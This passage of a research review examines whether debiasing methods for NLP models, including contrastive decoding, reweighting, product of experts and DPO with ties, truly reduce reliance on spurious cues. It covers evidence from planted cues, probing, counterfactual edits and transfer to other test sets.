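Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, ran such a control on vision-language models. These models sometimes claim that an image contains an object that isn't there, and the POPE benchmark tests this with questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?". Half of the correct answers are "yes". Contrastive decoding tries to reduce the errors by computing the score s of each answer twice, the second time with a distorted image:

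new score = (1 + α) · s(image) − α · s(distorted image)

The distorted image is supposed to bring out answers that come from language priors, so that the subtraction removes them. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding* (2024) reports that distorting the instruction instead improved accuracy on POPE by 7.0%, and attributes this to less reliance on language priors.

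Yin and colleagues found that the models mostly answered "no" when given distorted images, so the subtraction in visual contrastive decoding makes "yes" more likely for almost any question. This helps if a model answers "yes" too rarely. On one part of POPE, LLaVA-v1.5-7B answered "yes" 39.2% of the time and had an accuracy of 87.1%. Visual contrastive decoding raised its accuracy to 88.6%, and a control that answered "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close raised it to 89.6%. On another part, where the model already answered "yes" 54.0% of the time, contrastive decoding lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%.

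Some of the published gains also came from a rule that discards improbable answers, which matters when the model samples its answers at random. This rule alone added 1.2 to 1.6 points. It beat the full instruction-based method in all nine comparisons, although visual contrastive decoding scored 0.1 to 1.2 points higher than the rule. Yin and colleagues conclude that the gains are unrelated to hallucination. The controls support this conclusion well for POPE, but they don't account for the whole gain.

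Uninformative training can also produce gains outside debiasing. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning. Random rewards raised its accuracy on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while the usual rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1. As *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes, other model families improved little or got worse, and researchers still disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the training algorithm amplifies behaviors the model already has.

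Another possible explanation is that the model had seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with newly generated calculations, and only correct rewards led to steady improvement.

The size of the random-reward gain is also disputed. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the baselines in this line of work, and Graphcore's summary of the study, *Spurious Rewards*, reports that other evaluations put the starting accuracy at 64.3% instead of 49.4%. From the higher baseline, random rewards would add about 6.5 points and correct rewards about 14.2, so random rewards would produce less than half of the gain from correct rewards instead of almost three quarters.

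## Direct tests of which cues a debiased model uses

A control experiment can show that a gain was possible without the component credited for it, but not which features the trained model uses. Several groups have tried to measure this directly. The simplest approach is to build a dataset in which every cue is known.

### Planting two cues

Nobody has a complete list of the cues in FEVER or MNLI, but researchers who build cues into the data themselves can tell from a model's answers which ones it uses. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the procedure. The model trains on data where several features all predict the label. In the test examples, each feature points to a different answer, and the researchers score the model's answers against each feature. Agreement should be high for the feature the model learned and close to chance for the others. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs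 Choose?* (2021) did this with images in which colour, shape and scale predicted the label equally well. Networks with different architectures and starting weights mostly relied on the same cues.

In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) tested debiasing methods by building six tasks with two labels each and adding two cues to the training data. The debiasing method targeted the first cue and received no information about the second, which represents a cue that researchers haven't noticed.

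Three of the tasks use pairs of ten-number sequences. In the sum task, for example, the model decides whether the first five numbers of one sequence add up to more than the first five of the other. The targeted cue is a single token. A 1 somewhere in the input goes with the positive label, and a 2 goes with the negative label. The hidden cue is an overlap between the sequences. The label is positive if their last numbers match and negative if their second-to-last numbers match. The other three tasks use English sentences with similar cues, and require the model to recognise synonyms, evaluate "and" and "or", or work out what a pronoun refers to.

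In the data used to measure reliance, the two cues and the correct answer vary independently. The bias probability of a cue is the share of items containing it for which the model predicts the label that the cue suggests. It is 1 for a model that always follows the cue, 0 for one that always inverts it, and 0.5 for one that the cue does not influence. If the cue is right on half of the items, the bias probability is the gap between cue-aligned and cue-opposed items on a different scale:

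bias probability = 0.5 + (accuracy on aligned items − accuracy on opposed items) / 2

A value of 0.6 therefore corresponds to a gap of 20 percentage points. As with the gap, the effects of following the cue on some examples and inverting it on others can cancel out.

Ordinary training produced bias probabilities between 0.85 and 0.99 for the targeted cue. Reweighting and the product of experts lowered them to between 0.47 and 0.50 on all six tasks, and confidence regularisation to between 0.42 and 0.68. By this measure the methods mostly worked as designed. Each cell in the next table gives the bias probability for the hidden cue, followed by accuracy in percent on test items that contain neither cue. The results are averages over five seeds with BERT.

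| Task | Ordinary | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare first numbers | 0.534 / 94.5 | 0.590 / 94.0 | 0.603 / 94.0 | 0.587 / 85.5 |
| Compare sums | 0.606 / 83.0 | 0.904 / 80.1 | 0.627 / 80.8 | 0.563 / 76.8 |
| Divisibility of sums | 0.687 / 49.9 | 0.995 / 49.9 | 0.992 / 50.0 | 0.760 / 49.9 |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 0.750 / 67.6 | 0.999 / 67.1 | 1.000 / 70.1 | 0.825 / 66.6 |
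| "And" and "or" | 0.637 / 100.0 | 0.904 / 99.7 | 0.746 / 93.8 | 0.627 / 99.1 |
| Pronouns | 0.727 / 50.2 | 1.000 / 51.1 | 1.000 / 50.6 | 0.652 / 49.8 |

On the sum task, reweighting mostly shifted the model from the targeted cue to the hidden one. The bias probability of the targeted cue fell from 0.978 to 0.499, while that of the hidden cue rose from 0.606 to 0.904. Accuracy without cues fell by about three points. On the pronoun task, which BERT never learned, the reweighted model followed the hidden cue every time it occurred.

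A test set aimed only at the targeted cue would have made the reweighting look successful. With a bias probability of 0.978, the ordinary model can get at most 4% of items right when the targeted cue misleads. The reweighted model does about equally well whether that cue is right or wrong. Even if the hidden cue were present in every item and right only half the time, the reweighted model's accuracy would be roughly 40% to 60%. It would therefore gain at least 36 points over the ordinary model, even though it is slightly worse at comparing sums.

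### Where debiasing did less harm

Reweighting and the product of experts consistently increased reliance on the hidden cue. Ravichander and colleagues write that debiasing in general does this, but confidence regularisation lowered reliance on the hidden cue on three of the six tasks. It was not clearly the better method, because it also had the lowest accuracy without cues on four tasks. A large switch to the other cue is not inevitable, since on the sum task reweighting and the product of experts removed the targeted cue's influence equally well, but the hidden cue's bias probability was 0.904 with reweighting and only 0.627 with the product of experts.

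Debiasing did the least harm on the easiest number task, comparing the first numbers. All three methods raised the hidden cue's bias probability by only 0.05 to 0.07, and two of them kept accuracy at 94%. In a second experiment, Ravichander and colleagues left the hidden cue out of the data. Debiasing then clearly made the model better at the task itself, raising accuracy from 86.7% with ordinary training to 95.5% with reweighting and 95.2% with the product of experts.

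Without a hidden cue, the product of experts lowered accuracy on the sum task from 85.3% to 69.8%, and none of the methods got more than about three points above chance on the divisibility and pronoun tasks. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that debiasing can help when a model is able to learn the task but takes a shortcut, and cannot be expected to help when the task is beyond the model. In the second case, debiasing can remove the only cue the model is able to use.

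On the synonym task, reweighting and the product of experts suppressed the targeted cue better as the training set grew. When the researchers added wrong labels, ordinary training and confidence regularisation relied more on the targeted cue, while the other methods relied more on the hidden one. Models relied most on the hidden cue when the researchers deleted all examples with the targeted cue.

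It is less clear how much of the switch the methods cause. The ordinary model may make little use of the hidden cue only because following the targeted cue already gives low training loss. A fairer comparison would be an ordinary model trained on data that contains the hidden cue but not the targeted one. If its bias probability on the sum task were also about 0.9, reweighting would have worked as well as removing the targeted cue from the data, and the hidden cue would be a separate problem. If the probability were much lower, reweighting itself would be moving the model towards the hidden cue.

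The planted cues are also simpler than real ones. The methods received exact information about which examples contained the targeted cue, whereas a real bias-only model makes mistakes. It also detects many cues at once. A claim-only model for FEVER, for instance, detects both "did not" and "failed to", so neither is hidden from the method. But it cannot detect cues in how the claim and evidence match, and the hidden cue in these experiments is of this kind. Real datasets probably contain more than two cues, most of them weaker, and some overlap with features that matter for the task.

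The results show that a debiased model can switch cues while appearing more robust, but not how often this happened in the published experiments on FEVER and MNLI. The same conclusions held for DeBERTa-large, a stronger model than BERT, but Ravichander and colleagues did not test models that do a task without being trained on it.

### Measuring what the representations contain

With real datasets, researchers can check whether a model's internal representation of an input contains information about a cue. Mendelson and Belinkov kept BERT fixed and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell from BERT's vector for a whole premise-hypothesis pair whether all words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. Two other probes predicted whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise and whether the hypothesis or claim contains a negative word, such as "not" or "never". In each probing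 dataset, half of the examples had the property being predicted.

A probe may reach similar accuracy on two properties even if it learns one from a few examples and needs thousands for the other, because the second is harder to extract from the vectors. Mendelson and Belinkov therefore also measured minimum description length, which is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors.

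To estimate this length, they used a procedure called online coding. The sender transmits a first block of yes/no labels at one bit each. Sender and receiver then both train the same probe on this block, and the sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a confident and correct prediction costs almost nothing. Both sides retrain the probe on all labels so far and continue with the next block. For n yes/no labels,

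compression = n / total number of bits

A compression of 1 means the vectors did not help. The overlap dataset for MNLI has 18,542 training pairs, so a compression of 3.2 corresponds to about 5,800 bits and a compression of 4.9 to about 3,800.

| BERT model | Overlap, MNLI | Subsequence, MNLI | Negative words, FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.37 |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.64 |
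| Ordinary training | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.97 |
| Debiased models | 3.6 to 4.9 | 3.9 to 4.7 | 3.00 to 3.31 |

Ordinary training on MNLI makes the overlap cues much easier to extract, and they were easier still to extract from all eight debiased models. With the focal loss, stronger debiasing increased this effect, as compression rose when Mendelson and Belinkov raised γ from 1 to 4. This does not seem to be due to a more general improvement in the representations. On nine probes for other linguistic properties, such as verb tense and subject number, the debiased models scored only slightly higher than the ordinary model, and most of the differences were within the variation between seeds.

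The FEVER results are much weaker. Ordinary training raised compression for negative words by 1.33, and debiasing added at most another 0.34. With the product of experts and a claim-only bias model, compression was 3.00 ± 0.05, compared with 2.97 ± 0.10 for ordinary training. Accuracy on FEVER-Symmetric nevertheless rose from 56.0% to 61.9%. On this dataset, the cue seems about as easy to extract after debiasing as after ordinary training.

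Mendelson and Belinkov also claim that the more a method improves accuracy on the challenge set, the more extractable it makes the cue. Six of their seven correlations between challenge-set accuracy and extractability were positive, ranging from 0.289 to 0.757, with 0.626 for the subsequence cue on MNLI. The correlation for negative words on MNLI was −0.257. But each correlation is based on only six to eight models, so none is significant at the 5% level by itself. The models are also not independent, because several use variants of the same method.

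A gain on HANS doesn't always come with a more extractable cue. On SNLI, confidence regularisation raised accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs of HANS from 48.4% to 62.0%, even though compression for overlap fell from 4.6 to 4.2.

### Information that a model may not use

The main reply to probing results is that a model need not use everything its representations contain. Ravichander and colleagues study answers instead of representations for this reason. Mendelson and Belinkov partly agree. Some of their MNLI models did not improve on the hard subset even though compression rose, which they take as a sign that a cue's accessibility can be separate from the model's predictions. They also note that information about negation may be useful for the task.

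A model that handles the cue well may encode more information about it. To avoid being misled by word overlap, a model could detect that the overlap is high and then check the word order more carefully. An ordinary model that treats overlap as a sign of entailment does not have to represent overlap separately from entailment. But a model that inverts the cue also has to detect it. Higher compression is therefore compatible with both better inference and a reversed shortcut, and the probe cannot distinguish them.

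The results are still evidence against the claim that debiasing works by making the model unable to detect the cue. If it did, compression should fall towards the level of the pretrained model, and it did not for any of the debiased models in these tables. To test directly whether the models use information about the cue, researchers would have to remove it from the vector, leave other information intact, and see whether the answers change.

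### Agreement with the bias-only model

A test that takes less work compares the losses of the debiased model and the bias-only model example by example. If both rely on the same cue, their losses should be high and low on the same examples. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found that the bias-only model's losses correlated less with their debiased models' losses than with an ordinary model's. The method with the lower correlation also had the higher accuracy. For the hypothesis cues in MNLI, that was the product of experts, tested on the hard subset, and for HANS it was the focal loss.

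This match is weaker support than it seems, because the two results are largely the same finding. The hard subset consists of examples that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong, so the bias-only model also tends to have a high loss on them. A model that improves on these examples lowers its own loss where the bias-only model's loss is high, and this by itself reduces the correlation.

It is also unclear how low the correlation should be. A model that ignored the cue completely could still have losses that correlate with the bias-only model's, for instance because both will have a high loss on mislabeled examples. A correlation of zero might then mean that the model works against the cue. A model trained on data without the cue would give a useful reference value, but this is possible only with planted cues, not with MNLI.

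Most debiasing methods assume that the main model would use the same cue as the bias-only model on any example the bias-only model gets right. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested this more basic assumption on examples that both models classified correctly. The main model was BERT with ordinary training, and the bias-only models were a BERT that saw only the hypothesis or claim and a TinyBERT that saw the full input.

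For each example, they removed one word at a time and recorded how far the raw score of the correct label fell, which gave a list of numbers for each model, one per word. They then computed the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is high if the same words matter to both models. To find out what counts as similar, they asked two annotators to judge 250 examples in each of four settings. The cosine similarity predicted these judgements well. In 93% to 97% of random pairs with one example judged similar and one judged different, the similar one had the higher value.

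| Dataset and bias-only model | Both models right, share of all examples | Handled differently, share of those |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, hypothesis only | 54.8% | 32.0% |
| MNLI, TinyBERT | 62.0% | 32.4% |
| FEVER, claim only | 63.1% | about a third |
| FEVER, TinyBERT | 66.6% | close to half |

In one MNLI example, the hypothesis-only model predicted contradiction mostly because of the word "never". The main model also used "worked" in the premise and "never worked" in the hypothesis, which is much closer to the actual reason for the contradiction. Debiasing would reduce the weight of this example even though the main model was already learning something useful from it. With the hypothesis-only model, this kind of mismatch affects about a sixth of MNLI validation examples.

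The shares in the table do not measure the success of debiasing, because the main model was not debiased. They also do not show that the main model used no cues in these examples, since, as Amirkhani and Pilehvar note, it may have used a different cue. Similarity does not prove reliance on a cue either, because a competent model should also use a word such as "never". In the hypothesis-only comparison, the lists cover only words in the hypothesis, so two models can appear similar even if one of them also makes close use of the premise.

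The mismatch was rarest for contradictions and refuted claims, except in the comparison with TinyBERT on MNLI. For these labels, the main model usually depended on the same words as the bias-only model, as one would expect if negation is the cue models use most readily. Amirkhani and Pilehvar suggest taking the label into account and reducing the weight of supported claims less.

They also think the large mismatch for TinyBERT on FEVER explains why Sanh and colleagues gained less on FEVER-Symmetric than researchers who used a claim-only model. Mendelson and Belinkov's comparison in a single codebase does not support this. Training the product of experts jointly with each kind of bias-only model gave accuracies on FEVER-Symmetric of 61.4% with TinyBERT and 61.9% with the claim-only model.

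These findings are consistent with the lower loss correlation that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues reported, but they limit what we can conclude from it. Two models can have similar losses on an example for different reasons, so agreement in outcomes is at best an indirect measure of which cues a model uses.

### Changing the cue and nothing else

The most direct test of whether a model relies on a cue is to change only that cue and measure how much the model's output changes. This is difficult with "did not", because changing it also changes the claim's meaning. It is easier with cues such as emojis or irrelevant details, and recent work on preference learning makes use of this.

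In preference learning, a language model trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. If the preferred responses also tend to be longer or more flattering, the model may learn to favour length or flattery. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, study this problem with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common training method. A model trained with DPO implicitly gives each response a reward, which is higher the more training has increased the response's probability. The margin m between two responses A and B is the difference between their rewards:

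m = β · [log(p(A) / p₀(A)) − log(p(B) / p₀(B))]

Here p is the probability after training, p₀ is the probability before it, and β is a constant. If A and B differ only in the cue, the margin m should be zero. Moya and colleagues measure reliance on the cue as the average of m² over many such pairs, which they call the counterfactual energy. Because m is squared, following the cue and inverting it both increase the energy and cannot cancel out.

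In the main example, the model recommends one of two invented hotels. Which hotel is better depends on price, distance and star rating, plus a fixed random term. Seven other details, such as the age of the building and the number of employees, have no effect on quality but usually go with the better hotel in training. To change only the cue, the researchers copy these seven details from another hotel into the description. A second task uses real responses from a safety dataset. The safe response is always preferred, and the researchers insert small blue diamond emojis into the responses, usually more into the safe one.

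Moya and colleagues test each model on three versions of the data. In the first, the cue is related to quality as it was in training. In the second, the relation is reversed, as in VQA-CP. In the third, the cue carries no information about quality, as in a balanced set. They use the third version to check for inversion, which would raise accuracy on the second version but not on the third.

The debiasing method adds ties to the training data. A tie is a pair of responses that differ only in the cue, with the preferred one chosen at random. The table gives results for the hotel task with Llama-3.2-1B, averaged over three seeds. Both tie-trained models used all 2,000 available ties. One started from the original language model, and the other continued from the ordinarily trained model.

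| Training | Cue as in training | Cue reversed | Cue uninformative | Counterfactual energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 97.8 | 30.5 | 73.4 | 27.38 |
| With ties, from the original model | 97.9 | 95.3 | 95.8 | 0.48 |
| With ties, continued | 98.6 | 80.2 | 86.9 | 32.75 |

Training from the original model worked by every measure. Accuracy was almost the same with a reversed cue as with an uninformative one, so there is no sign of inversion. The energy fell from 27.38 to 0.48, so the typical margin between two equally good hotels (the square root of the energy) fell from 5.2 to 0.7. In DPO, a margin of 5.2 corresponds to a 99.5% preference for one of the two hotels, and a margin of 0.7 to a 67% preference.

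Continued training raised accuracy by almost 50 points on the reversed data and by 13.5 points where the cue was uninformative, but the energy also rose. On the emoji task, accuracy with an uninformative cue rose from 71.1% to 81.7%, while the energy also rose, from 20.69 to 24.65. Moya and colleagues conclude that higher accuracy does not by itself show that a model has stopped using the cue.

However, the energy has the weakness that it depends on the overall size of the margins. A model that trains for longer may give larger margins to all pairs, including those that differ in real quality. If the quality part of the margin grows more than the cue part, the cue decides fewer comparisons and accuracy improves, even though the energy rises. Dividing the energy by the average squared margin between responses of different quality would show whether this happened.

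A comparison between two base models hints that scale matters, though the Qwen result comes from a single seed. After ordinary training on the hotel task, Qwen3-4B scored 12.7% with the cue reversed and 60.9% with it uninformative, compared with 30.5% and 73.4% for Llama. Judged by accuracy, Qwen depended more on the irrelevant details than Llama did, but its energy was lower, at 22.21.

Accuracy and energy agreed much better among models trained from the original Llama. With only 500 ties, choosing those with the largest absolute margins gave 92.9% accuracy when the cue was uninformative and an energy of 1.38. Choosing them at random gave 85.7% accuracy and an energy of 5.12.

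Because the measure uses the same kind of edit as the training, it covers only the cue the researchers already know about. A model could score close to zero and still depend on another cue, as in the experiments with hidden cues. Moya and colleagues also acknowledge that their tasks are controlled and that natural preference data would require edits that leave the quality of a response unchanged.

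Such edits are hard to make for response length, the cue that worries researchers most. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), which deals with reward models, whose scores guide the training of a language model, notes that it is difficult to turn a response of length 100 into an otherwise equivalent one of length 50. Its method instead makes the reward model's internal representation statistically independent of length, which requires no edited pairs. The paper acknowledges that this independence is necessary, but not sufficient, for a model's scores to be unaffected by length. The independence could also hold in a model where added length raises the scores of some responses and lowers those of others.

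*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to write the edited responses. The model is prompted to change one attribute, for example by making an answer less accurate, and to leave the rest alone as far as possible. The paper calls the results imperfect approximations. They may be good enough for training data, but they are less reliable for measuring how much a reward model relies on the attribute, because it may be reacting to some other change in the text.

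*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tests for reliance on length observationally and for reliance on flattery by editing responses. It plots average reward against the length of the preferred responses to mathematical problems, and finds a much weaker relation for its own method than for others. Longer solutions may also be better or belong to different problems, so the correct relation is not necessarily flat. For flattery, it inserts a sycophantic prefix into test responses with a probability of 0.3 and measures how much the reward model's accuracy changes. This test comes closer to measuring reliance because the researchers control where the prefix appears. But accuracy changes only when the prefix reverses a comparison, so measuring the change in each response's reward would reveal smaller effects too.

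## Whether a gain on one test set carries over to others

A debiasing gain can carry over to new examples of the same cue, to examples with a different cue, or to ordinary data from another source, and a method may achieve one without the others. For instance, a model that no longer relies on word overlap might do well on any sentence pair with high overlap but still treat "not" as a sign of contradiction.

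### New examples of the same cue

On FEVER, the gains that Utama and colleagues found on the first symmetric set persisted on the second version but were smaller. For word overlap, the question is whether gains on the artificial sentences of HANS also appear on sentences that people wrote. In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) trained BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on MNLI and tested them on SNLI pairs, which they sorted by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise.

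Some SNLI pairs have complete overlap but no entailment. In one, a young lady hugs an old man in the premise, and a young man hugs him in the hypothesis. Ordinary BERT got 13.3% of such pairs right, but 99.7% of the entailed pairs with complete overlap.

The researchers then tried three remedies: a product of experts with TinyBERT as the weak model, training for 20 epochs instead of three, and further training on "forgettable" examples, which a simple bag-of-words model had never learned or had learned once and then forgotten. All three raised accuracy on the non-entailed pairs with complete overlap, and the product of experts raised it most. The gain on HANS therefore extends to natural sentences with the same cue, but so does the debiased models' drop in accuracy on entailed pairs, especially for BERT.

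The word-overlap cue affected a narrower range of examples than is usually assumed. Ordinary BERT already got 83.0% of the non-entailed pairs right when between 80% and just under 100% of the hypothesis words occurred in the premise.

### From one cue to another

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues debiased BERT against two kinds of cue in MNLI, separately and then together. One bias-only model took only the hypothesis as input, and the other used word overlap and related features. The hard subset in the table comes from the mismatched development set, whose genres do not occur in the training data.

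| Method | Cues targeted | MNLI hard subset | Gain | HANS | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 77.55 | | 61.88 | |
| Product of experts | hypothesis | 79.23 | +1.7 | 60.43 | −1.5 |
| Focal loss | hypothesis | 78.92 | +1.4 | 60.63 | −1.2 |
| Product of experts | overlap | 77.90 | +0.4 | 66.31 | +4.4 |
| Focal loss | overlap | 77.66 | +0.1 | 69.26 | +7.4 |
| Product of experts | both | 78.61 | +1.1 | 68.04 | +6.2 |
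| Focal loss | both | 78.36 | +0.8 | 69.10 | +7.2 |

Debiasing against one cue had practically no effect on reliance on the other. The 1.5-point loss on HANS is smaller than the ordinary model's standard deviation of 1.9 points across runs, so it is weak evidence of harm. The result is stronger evidence that the gain on the hard subset did not come from a general improvement in inference, which should have raised the HANS score too.

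Joint debiasing improved results on both sets. The joint product of experts multiplies the main model's probabilities by those of both bias-only models. If one of these gives every label the same probability, it has no effect on the product, so each cue affects the result only where it is informative. The joint focal loss averages the two bias-only predictions, which weakens the down-weighting of examples that only one of them predicts well. Suppose one bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 0.90 and the other gives it one third. With γ = 2, the example has a weight of 0.01 under the first model alone but 0.15 under the average. Joint debiasing still kept nearly all of the focal loss's gain on HANS.

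Sanh and colleagues' product of experts raised HANS accuracy by 6.3 points but did not improve accuracy on the MNLI hard test sets, although it should have helped with both negation and word overlap because TinyBERT had learned both cues. Accuracy was 76.54% on the matched hard set, compared with 76.96% for ordinary training, and 75.60% on the mismatched hard set, compared with 76.71%. Adding the ordinary loss gave a small gain on the matched set but none on the mismatched one (76.39%).

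A likely reason is that the product of experts also discounted the part of the task that TinyBERT had learned. TinyBERT got 46.65% of the matched hard set right, well above the 33% expected from guessing. Accuracy on the full matched MNLI set fell by 3.2 points, much more than on the hard set, so the debiased model may have relied less on hypothesis cues but also become worse at the task.

In Ravichander and colleagues' planted-cue experiments, debiasing a model against one cue often increased its reliance on another. The MNLI results show no clear shift like this, but they cover only two cues, both of which researchers already knew about.

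### Several families of test sets

*An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2020) is a broader study. The researchers applied two methods from Clark and colleagues, weighting and the product of experts, each to three cues in MNLI: word overlap, the hypothesis alone, and sentence length. They then tested every model on a range of challenge sets and on four general inference datasets.

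The table shows the change in points from the ordinary baseline, with weighting before the slash and the product of experts after it. The ensemble combines the three weighted models. The last column compares the baseline with a RoBERTa-base that had only ordinary training. The baseline's 83.5% on MNLI is typical of BERT-base.

| Test set | Baseline | Against overlap | Against hypothesis cues | Against length | Ensemble | RoBERTa-base |
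|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI hard subset | 72.2 | −1.3 / −0.8 | +0.4 / −0.4 | +0.4 / +0.1 | +0.4 | +4.4 |
| MNLI pairs that contradict surface patterns | 73.9 | −3.3 / −3.8 | +0.8 / −0.9 | +1.3 / −0.6 | 0.0 | +7.0 |
| HANS | 63.8 | +5.4 / +7.2 | +1.9 / 0.0 | −6.9 / −4.3 | +8.7 | +8.2 |
| Misleading word combinations | 65.4 | −0.6 / −1.2 | +1.7 / +3.5 | −0.5 / +1.5 | −0.5 | +8.7 |
| Word meaning, such as antonyms | 85.6 | +1.4 / +2.2 | +0.4 / −0.6 | +0.1 / −0.1 | +2.1 | +4.0 |
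| Premise and hypothesis swapped | 82.6 | −0.8 / −0.9 | −0.6 / −0.3 | −1.3 / +1.1 | +1.9 | +2.7 |
| Four general datasets, average | 58.0 | −1.2 / −1.4 | −0.5 / −1.3 | −0.1 / −0.5 | +0.1 | +4.0 |

The researchers conclude that each method helps on the test set that matches its cue but may not make the model more robust in general. Their results support the second claim better than the first. Debiasing against overlap clearly helped on HANS, but using a product of experts against hypothesis cues lowered accuracy on both sets that target those cues. Most of the other changes are small enough to be due to chance.

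Some gains carried over to a new test set that shares a cue with the old one. Debiasing against word overlap helped on the test set for word meaning, where the two sentences differ by only a few words and so overlap heavily. Debiasing against hypothesis cues helped on the set of misleading word combinations, which its creators built partly from single words in the hypothesis.

Combining the cues during training worked badly here. Multiplying the weights of all three cues lowered HANS accuracy to 54.6%, and multiplying all the bias-only probabilities lowered it to 61.5%. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had succeeded in debiasing jointly against two cues. The third cue may explain the difference, since debiasing against length alone lowered HANS accuracy by 4 to 7 points.

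The ensemble did much better, matching or beating the baseline on every set in the table except one. Its HANS score of 72.5% was higher than that of any of its three members. But averaging several models usually helps regardless of how they were trained, so the ensemble should be compared with an ensemble of three ordinary models.

RoBERTa-base improved in every row of the results. The same study also trained RoBERTa-base on four inference datasets totaling 1.35 million examples, instead of MNLI alone. Average accuracy rose from 77.8% to 80.7% on the challenge sets and from 62.0% to 63.4% on the general datasets. Part of this gain is not carry-over, because the added data included SNLI, the source of one of the hard subsets. However, HANS accuracy rose from 72.0% to 77.0%, although none of the added datasets consists of HANS sentences.

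### Low word overlap

A model biased toward entailment when overlap is high may also be biased toward non-entailment when overlap is low. Rajaee and colleagues call the second tendency the reverse bias and found it in both of their ordinary models. The table gives accuracy on SNLI pairs after training on MNLI.

| Share of hypothesis words in the premise | BERT, entailed | BERT, not entailed | RoBERTa, entailed | RoBERTa, not entailed |
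|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7 | 13.3 | 99.7 | 17.6 |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9 | 83.0 | 95.9 | 92.7 |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2 | 91.9 | 85.8 | 90.2 |
| Above 0 to under 20% | 55.5 | 96.7 | 68.6 | 96.0 |
| None | 61.6 | 95.2 | 77.2 | 93.6 |

In one simple pair, the premise "A couple sits in the grass" entails the hypothesis "People are outside," although they share no words. BERT got almost four in ten of the entailed pairs without shared words wrong. Some of these errors may not come from bias, since recognising that a couple are people takes knowledge that isn't needed when the hypothesis repeats the premise's words. But the errors go mostly in one direction, as they would if BERT used word overlap as a cue.

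None of the three debiasing methods fixed this problem. On pairs with little or no overlap, the debiased models performed about as well as the ordinary models and sometimes slightly worse. The problem cannot show up on HANS because all of its pairs have complete overlap.

The result is also some evidence against a strong general reluctance to answer "entailment" in debiased models. Such a reluctance should have lowered accuracy on entailed pairs with low overlap well below the baseline, but Rajaee and colleagues found the methods mostly ineffective on those pairs, with some signs of harm. This suggests that debiasing mainly changes how models treat pairs with high overlap, although it does not show that the models judge those pairs by their structure.

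In a further experiment, Rajaee and colleagues removed the many non-entailed pairs with high overlap from the forgettable examples and continued training on the rest. Accuracy on HANS barely changed, which complicates the usual explanation that gains on HANS come from such pairs teaching the model that the overlap rule fails. The result suggests that extra training on these counterexamples is not the main source of this method's gain. It does not show that counterexamples are unnecessary, because the model had already seen the removed pairs during its first round of training on MNLI.

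### Ordinary data from other sources

A general improvement should also appear on datasets that nobody designed around a cue. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested their SNLI-trained BERT models on twelve other datasets. On the ten outside MNLI, the gains averaged 1.2 points for the focal loss and 1.1 for the product of experts. They expected no gain on the two MNLI sets, whose cues resemble those of SNLI, and found changes between −0.8 and 0.0 points.

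Sanh and colleagues repeated six of these tests with their own product of experts. The two groups' results are side by side below.

| Target dataset | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, ordinary → product of experts | Gain | Sanh and colleagues, ordinary → product of experts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciTail (science questions) | 67.64 → 71.40 | +3.8 | 69.71 → 74.13 | +4.4 |
| SPR (roles of participants in events) | 59.85 → 62.45 | +2.6 | 58.27 → 62.82 | +4.6 |
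| FN+ (paraphrases) | 53.16 → 53.51 | +0.4 | 54.35 → 54.71 | +0.4 |
| DPR (pronouns) | 49.50 → 50.14 | +0.6 | 50.29 → 50.40 | +0.1 |
| AddOneRTE (added adjectives) | 87.34 → 87.86 | +0.5 | 86.82 → 85.53 | −1.3 |
| GLUE diagnostic set | 54.08 → 54.71 | +0.6 | 55.34 → 49.28 | −6.1 |

The gains on SciTail and SPR are the best evidence of transfer to ordinary data. They are larger than most gains on hard subsets, and two groups found them using different bias-only models and separate baselines. The small gains on FN+ and DPR are weak evidence of it. On DPR, both the ordinary and the debiased model scored about 50%, which is what guessing between two labels would give, so neither could do the task. Accuracy on the GLUE diagnostic set, which experts wrote to test many linguistic phenomena, clearly fell with the TinyBERT-based method.

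Both groups tuned the strength of debiasing on each target's development data, so their gains show how much debiasing can help when labelled examples from the new source are available. Neither group's gains on these targets tell us how well a single setting would work everywhere. For the GLUE diagnostic set, however, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tuned on MNLI instead and still gained 0.6 to 0.7 points.

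The results of *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* are closer to the situation without tuning. All six models debiased against a single cue scored 0.1 to 1.4 points below the baseline on the average of the four general datasets, which included SciTail. The training data also differed, since these models were trained on MNLI and the others on SNLI. MNLI covers many genres, so an ordinary model trained on it may have less to gain.

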